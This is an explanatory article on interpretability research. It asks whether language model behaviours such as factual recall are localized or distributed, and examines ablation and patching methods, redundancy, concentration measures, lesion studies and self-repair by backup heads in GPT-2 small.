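# Is a Neural Network's Behavior Localized or Distributed? What Each Experiment Can Show

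## What "localized" and "distributed" can mean

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by what happens inside it. Researchers often call a behavior localized if a few parts of the network produce it, and distributed if many parts do. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. In a typical experiment, a researcher disables or replaces parts of the network and looks at how the output changes.

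The standard example is factual knowledge. A language model will continue "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", so it must somehow connect the name to the language. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of when models learn to recall and to recognize facts, mentions as background that such associations seem to be in the network's MLP layers, one of its two main kinds of component. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched two models for the layers needed to recall a fact and concluded that no single layer holds it. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, concluded nearly the opposite, that one neuron gives access to much of what a model can recall about a person or a city. An engineer can hope to edit, delete or monitor a fact in one layer if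 that layer holds it. But if many layers share the fact, or a second set of layers can supply it alone, changing one layer may not change the model's answer.

### The parts of a transformer, and how to intervene on them

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, it keeps a vector called the residual stream and updates it in a series of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Hochman and colleagues used). Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. The MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its response.

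Heads and MLPs only ever add to the stream. If h₀ is the vector for the input token, and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer k, then the stream ends up holding

h = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

with one pair of terms for each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call this additive view central, because it lets a researcher attribute the result to individual components. (It omits a rescaling step.) From the final vector at the last position the model computes its logits, one score for each possible next token, and turns them into probabilities. Training fixes the network's weights. The numbers that the network computes from those weights on a particular prompt are its activations.

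Experiments usually compare two runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the corrupted run uses a prompt altered to change the answer. For example, Hochman and colleagues replace Merkel with Bill Gates, which changes the model's answer from "German" to "English". Ablation replaces an activation with one that lacks the information under study, such as zero or an average over many prompts. Patching copies an activation from one run into the other. If a clean activation restores "German" in the corrupted run, it carried enough information to determine the answer. A unit is whatever part the experimenter chooses to intervene on, such as a layer, a head, a neuron or a direction in activation space.

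### Definitions

Let N be the set of all units. For any set S of them, let v(S) be the model's score on the behavior after ablating every unit outside S. We scale the score so that the intact model gets v(N) = 1 and the model with every unit ablated gets 0. The score after ablating S itself is v(N∖S), where N∖S means all units except those in S. The notation comes from game theory, where v(S) is the worth of a coalition S. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) applied it to a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders, and scored the network with many combinations of its parts disabled.

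A set S is sufficient if v(S) is near 1. A behavior is localized if some small sufficient set S has v(N∖S) near 0, meaning that removing S destroys the behavior. It is jointly distributed if every sufficient set is large. It is redundant if at least two sufficient sets share no units.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out that a full model is trivially both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so a proposed mechanism is informative only if it is small enough to leave out most of the model. A very small circuit can also be uninformative. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched for sufficient circuits in simulated nervous systems built from biological wiring diagrams. In one of these systems, the input and output interface alone reproduced most of the response, a nearly empty circuit passed as sufficient, and the search did no better than removing neurons at random. A claim of sufficiency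 is therefore hard to interpret without the empty circuit's score for comparison.

Four units, A to D, are enough to show how the definitions come apart.

| Network | v(S) | Only A works | A removed | A and B removed | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier | 1 if S contains A, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | {A} |
| Equal shares | number of units in S, divided by 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | {A, B, C, D} |
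| All needed | 1 if S contains all four, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | {A, B, C, D} |
| Two copies | 1 if S contains A or B, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | {A} and {B} |

In the two-copies network, the behavior has two locations rather than a unique one, each as small as a location can be. No single removal has any effect, so a researcher who tried only single removals might conclude that the behavior has no location at all. That is true only of the equal-shares and all-needed networks.

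The labels can also overlap. In the two-copies network, the pair {A, B} is sufficient for the behavior, and removing the pair destroys it. If the network has a thousand units, two is a small number, so one could fairly call the behavior both redundant and localized in that pair. A behavior can also be both redundant and jointly distributed, as when any fifty of a hundred units are enough to produce it.

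Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general relation between what is sufficient for a behavior and what is necessary for it. A circuit is a subgraph of a network proposed as the mechanism of a behavior. To block the behavior for certain, one has to remove at least one unit from every sufficient circuit, so the smallest blocking set is the smallest set of units that includes one from each. A behavior with five separate copies therefore survives the removal of any four units, however small the copies are.

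The proof assumes that switching more units on never breaks a circuit that already works. The paper's toy example shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Six nodes feed into an XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and the whole network computes its second input, x₂. Node 1 equals x₂, nodes 2 and 3 both equal x₁, nodes 4 and 5 both equal x₁ XOR x₂, and node 6 is always 0. Node 1 alone is sufficient, and so are nodes 2 and 4 together, since x₁ cancels. But if node 1 is removed from the full network, node 2 cancels node 3, node 4 cancels node 5, and the output is always 0. Node 1 therefore passes both halves of the test for a localized behavior, even though nodes 2 and 4 can compute x₂ without it. Any network in which some units cancel others might behave this way, so when a behavior disappears after a removal, the network may still contain a second circuit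 that can produce it.

In the same toy network, a search for small circuits can return three nodes when one would be enough. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 together compute x₂, and removing any one of them breaks the result, so a search that tries one removal at a time could stop there.

Researchers also make claims that are weaker than any of these. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, calls processing near-discrete when a small sub-unit of the network is causally involved in handling one piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way, though it need not be the only sub-unit involved. One of her examples is a neuron in a translation model. Changing its activation turns a French verb from past to present tense. This shows that the neuron can affect tense, but not whether it is enough for tense or whether the model could do without it.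 Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a direction that steers refusal (a chat model's tendency to decline a request) may be one of several structures that matter to refusal.

Besides the network, v depends on the task, the tolerance for error, and what the experimenter puts in place of the ablated activations. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact when the task changes, so "where is this fact?" may have no answer until the task is specified. *ApproxBrain* confirmed that a published circuit of 148 neurons was sufficient for simulated walking, and found another neuron that improved the match but wasn't required, so whether to include that neuron depends on the tolerance. Hadad and colleagues tested replacement values on classifiers for four image datasets. They took circuits found by replacing activations with zeros and let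 the replacement values vary over a continuous range. The circuits then matched the full model in only 38 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

### From rat brains to distributed representations

The distinction is much older than transformers. The psychologist Karl Lashley destroyed parts of the cortex in rats and tested what the animals still remembered. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that small lesions had at most passing effects, and that after larger ones the amnesia grew with the extent of the injury and, within wide limits, did not depend on its location. He saw that this result would fit either specialized cells for a habit scattered widely and evenly, or no specialized cells at all. He called his findings equipotentiality and mass action (quoted in W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*). Equipotentiality is the capacity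 of any intact part to take over what a destroyed part did, which is a form of redundancy, and mass action is a loss in proportion to the damage, as in the equal-shares network. Neither held everywhere, since Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, noted that some functions depended on one area in an all-or-nothing way. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, applied the distinction to artificial networks. A local representation gives each entity its own computing element, while a distributed one represents each entity as a pattern of activity over many elements, each of which takes part in many patterns. They described their scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", and saw no conflict with the evidence for specialized brain regions because the patterns spread out only within a module.

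### Three questions that papers run together

That last phrase separates two kinds of spread. A variable may occupy thousands of neurons in one layer, or a handful of neurons in each of twenty layers, and people call both distributed. Someone who ablates whole layers will find the first arrangement localized and the second spread out. Part of the disagreement about facts probably comes from this difference. Hochman and colleagues count layers, and the sets they found averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, with the input embedding counted as one. Yona and colleagues rank neurons. In another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron for 99 percent of 200 well-known entities lay in the first six layers, and suppressing it selectively damaged recall for 131 of them. They suggest that such neurons are anchors that give access to distributed factual circuits. If so, one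 neuron could identify the person in the prompt and several layers could then work out that person's mother tongue, so both groups could be right. The neuron evidence is also weaker in the other six models that Yona and colleagues tested, so the two results may differ partly because the models do.

A network can also store information in its weights without that information being present in its activations. Hinton and colleagues observed that in a distributed memory, a pattern that is not active does not exist anywhere. The connection strengths only allow the network to recreate it, and since each connection helps store many patterns, nobody can point to where one memory is stored. Similarly, a transformer processing text about Bill Gates may have no trace of Merkel's native language in its activations, although its weights can still produce the answer on another prompt.

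The opposite mismatch is at least as common. Once early layers have added a piece of information to the residual stream, later layers inherit it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hochman and colleagues could freeze the vector at the entity's position after about the fifth layer, on average, and still get the right answer. A researcher searching the activations for the fact could find it in many later layers that did nothing to compute it. Ablation and patching act on activations, while the usual methods for editing facts change weights. Yona and colleagues chose reversible interventions on activations partly to keep the two separate. Barez and colleagues caution that even a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behavior.

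What a model uses in normal operation can also differ from what it merely has available. The definition of redundancy concerns availability, because v(S) measures what some units can do when others are disabled. In the two-copies network, the table would be the same whether B contributed on every run or only after A failed. *Bigram Subnetworks* notes that a redundant part may affect the behavior only after the primary circuit is ablated.

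Hochman and colleagues found an alternative set of layers for about 80 percent of facts in Llama and 83 percent in Qwen3. They say they do not know whether the model uses these layers for this purpose on an undisturbed run or whether they are leftovers of training. They also required only that the second set differ from the first, so the two sets could share layers. The percentages therefore do not measure redundancy in the strict sense.

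The single-neuron results raise the same issue. Yona and colleagues replaced a name with the placeholder X, gave the model an average entity vector at that position, and then activated one neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer from the real name, a correct answer appeared among its five most likely next tokens 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when they activated a neuron belonging to a different entity. The effect is large and specific, but they chose the activation strength separately for each entity, from a range that went up to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from the average. The test therefore shows what the neuron can do when strongly activated. Their suppression test also does more than remove the neuron, because it multiplies the neuron's activation by a negative number, which reverses its usual contribution. In their example, recall about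 Barack Obama fell to 12 percent of its normal level at a multiplier of −3, and it could fall much less if the neuron were simply removed.

### Why the answer depends on the unit

Hadad and colleagues let the user choose the unit. They used neurons for one image classifier and filters, which are larger units, for the others. This choice can determine whether a behavior counts as localized, since every behavior does if the whole network is one unit, and hardly any does if each weight is a unit.

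Less extreme choices of unit also matter. Suppose that the equal-shares network consists of four neurons and that the behavior depends on the sum of their activations. Removing one neuron lowers the score by a quarter, and only all four together are sufficient. Now suppose the unit is the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), along which all four activations rise equally. Removing the activations' component along that direction brings the sum to zero, and keeping only that component preserves the sum. The same computation is jointly distributed over neurons and localized in one direction, so a distributed code in Hinton's sense is compatible with a localized mechanism. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is another reason to look beyond single neurons.

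Some units are still better than others. Barez and colleagues explain that an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a computational meaning. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of the residual stream, so we learn little about the mechanism by counting how many of them a variable occupies.

Which parts of a network seem important can also depend on whether the unit studied is a neuron or a connection. In the Space Invaders network, Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced neuron 0 together with all eleven of its connections and saw little change in the score. When they cut connections one at a time, the most damaging cut was the link from neuron 0 to itself. Presumably neuron 0 without that link sends the rest of the network a harmful signal, whereas a silenced neuron sends nothing.

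What counts as "small" also depends on the unit. Six layers are nearly a fifth of the layers in Llama 3.1 8B, while six neurons are about 0.001% of the roughly half a million MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B.

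## Removing one part at a time

The simplest way to look for the location of a behavior is to disable one unit, leave the rest of the network alone, and see how far the score falls. With v as the score that a set of working units achieves, the effect of unit i is

eᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}) = 1 − v(N∖{i}).

Removing one unit tests whether the behavior depends on it while the rest of the network is intact. The test does not show whether the unit could produce the behavior alone, or whether the behavior would depend on it if another unit were also removed. Later units may compensate for the removal, in which case the measured effect understates the unit's normal contribution.

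### What to put in the unit's place

Every later layer of a transformer reads the residual stream, so an experimenter who removes a unit's output has to put another value in its place. Three replacements are common. To see how they differ, suppose that an attention head always adds 100 + x to the stream along some direction, where x is +1 if the answer is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John".

In zero ablation, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt and replaces the head's output with zeros. This removes both x and the 100, which later layers received on every prompt in training. The score may therefore drop sharply even if removing x alone would barely lower it. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives this as the reason to distrust zero ablation.

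Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which is 100 in the example. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both a head's mean and its variation around the mean, while mean ablation removes only the variation. But the head in the example never outputs exactly 100, and a head in a real network may likewise never produce its average output vector.

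In resample ablation, the experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. The inserted value is 101 or 99, both of which the head normally produces. But half the time, it is the value for the wrong name. This head then signals "John" while the other heads signal "Mary", a combination that may never have occurred in training. If later layers respond linearly, resampling and mean ablation give the same result on average, because the correct and reversed signals cancel. A loss that penalizes confident errors, such as the usual training loss, will still be higher under resampling.

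Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion is the loss of information that the unit carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it in an incoherent state. Only deletion is evidence of what the unit was for. To reduce spoofing, they replace the unit's value with the constant that does the least damage on average, a method they call optimal ablation. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average, because its expected loss is an average over the losses of the constants it might insert, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. Any extra damage from another such method is therefore due to spoofing.

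Optimal ablation avoids most of the damage done by mean, resampling, and zero ablation. Li and Janson compared them on a standard test called indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling, and 11 percent as much as zero ablation.

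Mean and resample ablation also depend on the reference prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these methods delete only information that varies across those prompts. If every prompt calls for a name, a head that signals "a name comes next" has the same output for all of them, so neither method will reveal that the model needs it. This is useful to someone who wants to know only how the model chooses between names, but the result doesn't cover everything the model does to complete the sentence.

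How much the replacement matters depends on the question. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked the 24 attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on factual recall. The first MLP ranked first whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another prompt (resampling), although the effect sizes differed. The replacement can matter more for the full ranking. Li and Janson used resampling from a prompt that differs only in the names as their reference. The ranking from mean ablation had a correlation of 0.83 with this reference, and the ranking from zero ablation only 0.59.

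The choice of replacement value matters far more when the experimenter keeps a few components and replaces the rest than when they replace only a few. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), results for the three replacements were within seven points of each other when the components identified for a prediction were removed. When only those components were kept, the model made the same prediction in 33 percent of cases with the rest set to zero, but in only 3 percent with the rest resampled. Zero ablation can also make a behavior look more distributed than it is. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation, presumably because zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb a relevant one in a later layer.

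### When every effect is small

In 2019, Michel and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, recounted in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). They zeroed each of the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early language model, one at a time, and found that most contributed very little to performance. Such a result does not by itself show that the behavior is distributed.

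That could be right, but redundancy would give the same result, as in the two-copies network. Heads may also be the wrong unit to remove. The relevant variable could lie along one direction that many heads contribute to, or in the MLPs, which an experiment on heads leaves untouched.

Removing a part may also seem to have no effect because the metric is too coarse. If the right answer leads its nearest rival by 3 logits and one head supplies 2 of them, removing that head still leaves a lead of 1. The model still answers correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change, even though the logit difference falls by two thirds. An experimenter can fix this by using a continuous metric, and can check for a badly chosen unit by trying others. Ruling out redundancy requires removing several units together.

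### When one effect is large

The opposite inference is that a unit contains a behavior because removing the unit destroys the behavior. This inference fails if the removal also destroys everything else. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They zeroed the 1 percent of parameters that mattered most across several languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The model's vocabulary has only about 150,000 tokens, so the damaged model did worse than a uniform guess.

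Such a model would fail almost any test, including Cui and colleagues' test of how well its activations predict brain scans of people listening to a story. They also removed randomly chosen parameters for comparison. That can show that the selected parameters matter unusually much, but not that they matter for language in particular. Their results from removing parameters important for a single language are more informative on this point, because the model kept working overall and the predictions got worse mainly for speakers of that language.

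Removing units is especially likely to cause general damage when the selection method favors units with large activations. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) raise this objection to AlKhamissi and colleagues' earlier claim that language models have a "language network" like the human brain's. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and showed that zeroing them harms the model. Hanna and colleagues reply that some outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. These neurons tend to show large differences on almost any comparison, and even storing their values less precisely severely degrades performance. Zeroing outliers could therefore explain the harm even if the model has no language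 network.

To help determine whether the selected neurons matter for more than their activation magnitude, an experimenter can zero random units from the same layers with matching magnitudes. If this does as much harm as zeroing the selected neurons, the harm isn't specific to those neurons. If it does less, the selected neurons matter for some other reason, but the experimenter still has to test tasks unrelated to language to see whether their role is specific to language.

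Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show why a random control is not enough by itself. They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models. For each example, they ranked attention heads and MLPs by their estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10 percent for at least half of the examples. For five of the six tasks, zeroing the circuit did clearly more harm than zeroing a random set with the same number and types of components, so the circuits were important by that standard.

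Then they zeroed the circuits of other tasks. On average, zeroing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. With a second ranking method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits had passed the random control because they contained mostly the same MLPs, which the model needed for every task. Li and Subramani obtained similar results with mean ablation.

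When the analysis used individual MLP neurons instead, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. But the neurons that recurred across at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9 percent of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6 percent for heads and MLPs. The neuron circuits were therefore specific to a task but varied from prompt to prompt. The circuits of heads and MLPs were stable across prompts but not specific to a task, so neither choice of unit gave a set of parts that one could call the task's location.

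### Measuring concentration

Words like "few" and "spread out" are vague, and a number makes it easier to compare two models or tasks. One option is to sort the effects from largest to smallest and count how many units it takes to reach 90 percent of their sum. Another is the participation ratio,

PR = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)² / (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²).

The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the units' effects, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if a single unit has all the effect and n if all n units have equal effects. Suppose four units have effects of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum is 1, and the sum of squares is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36, so the participation ratio is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Three units are needed to reach 90 percent of the sum.

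| Network | Effects of removing A, B, C, D | Sum | Units for 90% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unequal shares | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Equal shares | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All needed | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two copies | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

If two units each carry all of a behavior, removing either one alone has no effect. Every measured effect should then be zero, which makes the participation ratio 0/0. In practice, measurement error will hide this. If a thousand units have true effects of zero and the measurement errors are normally distributed, the absolute values of the measured effects have a participation ratio of about 1000 × 2/π, or 640. An experimenter might therefore report that the behavior is spread over hundreds of units.

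The participation ratio can also single out the wrong unit. Suppose that A and B are copies, either of which can supply 95 percent of the score, and that C supplies the other 5 percent. Removing A or B alone has no effect because the other copy remains, so the only nonzero effect is C's 0.05. The participation ratio is then exactly 1, which suggests that the behavior is perfectly localized in a unit that supplies only 5 percent of the score. Reporting the sum of the effects guards against both mistakes, since a sum far below 1 means that single removals have failed to account for the behavior.

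The ratio can also be misleading when some effects are negative. For example, effects of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 give a ratio of one third, which is not a meaningful number of units. Researchers can avoid this by taking absolute values or by treating helpful and harmful units separately.

### Language, arithmetic and double dissociation

Some researchers ask whether two tasks depend on different units, rather than counting the units behind one task. Hanna and colleagues compared five formal tasks, which require correct language (such as making a verb agree with its subject), with five functional tasks, which use language for something else (such as naming a country's capital). If models had a language network, the formal tasks should share it.

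One study examined edges, the connections between components, in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, it ranked the edges by estimated effect and found the fewest top-ranked edges that recovered 85 percent of the model's performance when all other edges carried activations from a corrupted prompt. This tests whether a set of edges is sufficient for that level of performance, which removing single units cannot do. These sets, called circuits, averaged between 0.4 and 4.75 percent of a model's edges, depending on the task.

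The circuits for formal tasks had little in common. The median pair of formal tasks shared 15 percent of the edges that appeared in either circuit, compared with 11 percent for both functional and mixed pairs. Hanna and colleagues then ran each task with another task's circuit and scaled the results so that 0 was the score on the corrupted prompt and 1 was the full model's score. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Across the two groups, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which group the circuit came from. Clustering the tasks by these scores cleanly separated the formal tasks from the functional ones.

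One possibility is that the formal tasks draw on a common pool of mechanisms, and that several combinations of them can each solve a given task. That would be a form of redundancy, but the evidence for it is thin, because a circuit that recovers 11 percent of another task's performance is far from sufficient for that task.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, applied the same method to a narrower contrast with better controls. They posed the same sums in digits and in words to check that a circuit reflects arithmetic rather than notation, and found that it mostly did. On sums in words, Qwen3-8B's circuit for sums in digits scored 0.53, while its circuit for sums in words scored 0.57. They conclude that language and arithmetic rely on largely separate circuits.

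The raw scores for Qwen3-8B are less symmetrical than that conclusion suggests. The arithmetic circuit scored between −0.01 and 0.07 on the three language tasks (subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns and category words). But the circuits for those tasks scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on arithmetic, up to nearly half the arithmetic circuit's own score of 0.60. The separation was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where the circuits for the same language tasks scored at most 0.09 on arithmetic, against 0.41 for the arithmetic circuit. Scores for random sets of edges of the same size would help show whether the language circuits contain something useful for arithmetic or whether random edges can also reach 0.23.

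In what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, damage to one region impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to another region impairs task 2 and spares task 1. If only the first half held, task 1 might just be harder and so more sensitive to any damage. The second half rules this out, because neither task can then be more sensitive to damage in general. A double dissociation also shows that the two tasks don't depend on exactly the same units in exactly the same way.

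A double dissociation, in which removing region A impairs only task 1 and removing region B impairs only task 2, does not show that either task is localized. Each task might need its own set of five hundred units. The result also does not show that either region is sufficient for its task, or that the tasks share no other parts of the network. If each removal just hurts one task more than the other, both tasks may still rely heavily on the same regions. For example, suppose region A supplies 60 percent of task 1 and 40 percent of task 2, and region B supplies the rest of both. Removing A would hurt task 1 more, and removing B would hurt task 2 more.

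*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) reports a lesion experiment on six models, which judged whether sentences obeyed a rule. Some rules followed the hierarchical structure of natural language, and others depended only on word position, such as putting "doesn't" in fifth place. For each kind of rule, the researchers combined the top 1 percent of neurons from each of its grammars and replaced their activations with averages. As a control, they removed the same number of random neurons from each layer.

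Removing the hierarchical set hurt hierarchical judgments more than removing the positional set did, and the reverse held for positional judgments. Random removals did less harm than either. But Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen model showed no such selectivity, and the results for Japanese were inconsistent. Since the differences were relative, the result is closer to the 60/40 example than to a clean double dissociation. Every test was a grammaticality judgment, so the results don't show how much these neurons matter for other tasks.

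### Comparing architectures

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that how distributed a model's behaviors are depends more on the design of its attention layers than on its size. Researchers have often assumed that behaviors become more distributed as models grow. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries and keys, which determine the positions it attends to, and its own values, which determine what it copies from them. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped one, and removed heads in order of importance until 80 percent of the performance was gone.

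| Heads removed for 80% damage | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts known to all models in the family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Recalling facts known to the model itself | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |

(Pythia-160M cannot continue repeated sequences in the first place, so its entry there means little. For fact recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper gives one head in its table and eight in its text.)

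The contrast is large, but the two columns use different units. Removing a head in Qwen2.5 removes shared values, which disables six or seven query heads at once. Counted in query heads, the Qwen models need six or seven removals to lose the indirect object, more than Pythia needs. The advantage on repeated sequences may disappear as well. Only the difference in factual recall is clearly too large for the mismatch in units to explain.

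That difference may in turn reflect general damage. In the two larger Qwen models, the top head for factual recall and the top head for indirect objects belong to the same group of query heads in the first attention layer. Every later layer receives that layer's output, so removing a head there could harm nearly anything the model does. Removing the top head in Qwen2.5-1.5B also lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 175 percent, which means the model came to prefer the wrong name. Losing information about the names should leave the model undecided, so the removal probably did something more, such as spoofing. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle layers, which caused no damage. Removing other first-layer heads and testing an unrelated task would have been a stronger control.

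Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the attention design. The number of removals needed to disrupt recall also depends on the prompts. Pythia-6.9B lost its recall after 4 removals when tested on the 357 facts it knew, but only after 93 when tested on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew. This difference is larger than many of the differences between the families.

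*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two more closely matched models, OLMo and OLMoE, which have the same tokenizer, number of layers and training corpus. OLMo is a dense model, so every token passes through the whole of each MLP. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with 64 smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to 8 of them.

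Wang and colleagues wanted to imitate aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, in language models. Broca's aphasia mainly impairs grammatical speech, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers first zeroed one unit at a time (an expert in OLMoE, a hidden dimension of the MLP in OLMo) and recorded the change in accuracy on a range of grammatical tests. Separately, they trained each model further on transcripts from people with each kind of aphasia, and used the gradients to find the 2 percent of units most involved in learning each kind. They then checked how much zeroing each of those units had changed accuracy on the grammatical tests.

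In the dense model, the importance of the selected units was spread across many grammatical phenomena, and the Broca and Wernicke units looked much alike. In the mixture-of-experts model, the selected experts formed clearer groups, each important for particular phenomena. When Wang and colleagues overwrote the selected units with random weights, scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test fell further than after random lesions of the same size. The models showed a similar contrast as the lesions grew, with scores for the two kinds of damage converging in the dense model and diverging in the mixture-of-experts model.

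This fits the idea that experts specialize, but the comparison has the same weakness as Venkatesh's. An expert is a complete small MLP, while a hidden dimension is only a small part of one. Larger units can produce clearer blocks even if the computation is equally spread out, so a fairer test would group the dense model's dimensions into sets as large as an expert. The random lesions matched the targeted ones in number but not in activation magnitude, and the tests covered only language, so the targeted units may also support many other functions.

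## How self-repair is measured

When an experimenter removes a unit, later units receive a changed input from the residual stream and may compensate for part of the loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and they first found it in GPT-2 small while studying the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One can find the right answer, "Mary", by listing the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The paper scores the model by the logit of the correct name ("Mary") minus the logit of the repeated name ("John"). This difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3 percent of examples.

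They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out roughly this procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), bring this information to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two other heads, called negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

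Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, none repeated. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, even though these heads had the largest positive direct influence on the answer. The researchers then searched the altered model for heads that now influenced the answer directly and called the eight strongest backup name mover heads.

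Wang and colleagues chose these eight heads by their influence after the removal, not by how much that influence had grown, so the term "backup" doesn't mean that they did nothing before. In the intact model, four already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two copied the subject, "John".

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much eight backup heads contributed before and after the name movers were removed. In the intact model, the backups together already added 0.57 to the logit difference, equal to about a fifth of its value of 2.57. After the name movers were removed, the backups added 1.68, roughly three times as much, and the logit difference fell only to 2.29.

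### Direct effect, total effect and the formula

Gong and colleagues' figures combine two measurements, what some heads add to the answer and what happens to the output as a whole. To compare such measurements, let w be the vector that converts the final residual stream into the logit of the answer. Because the stream is a sum of outputs, the logit is one too, apart from the final rescaling:

logit = w·h₀ + w·a₁ + w·m₁ + w·a₂ + w·m₂ + …

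A unit's direct effect is its term in this sum, which is what its output adds to the logit if later units stay as they are. A researcher can compute it from a clean run without removing anything. The total effect, which ordinary ablation measures, is the change in the logit when the researcher replaces the unit's output and lets later units respond.

A component's total effect can be larger or smaller than its direct effect. An S-inhibition head adds little to the logit of "Mary" directly, but the name movers depend on it, so its total effect can be much larger. Self-repair makes the total effect smaller.

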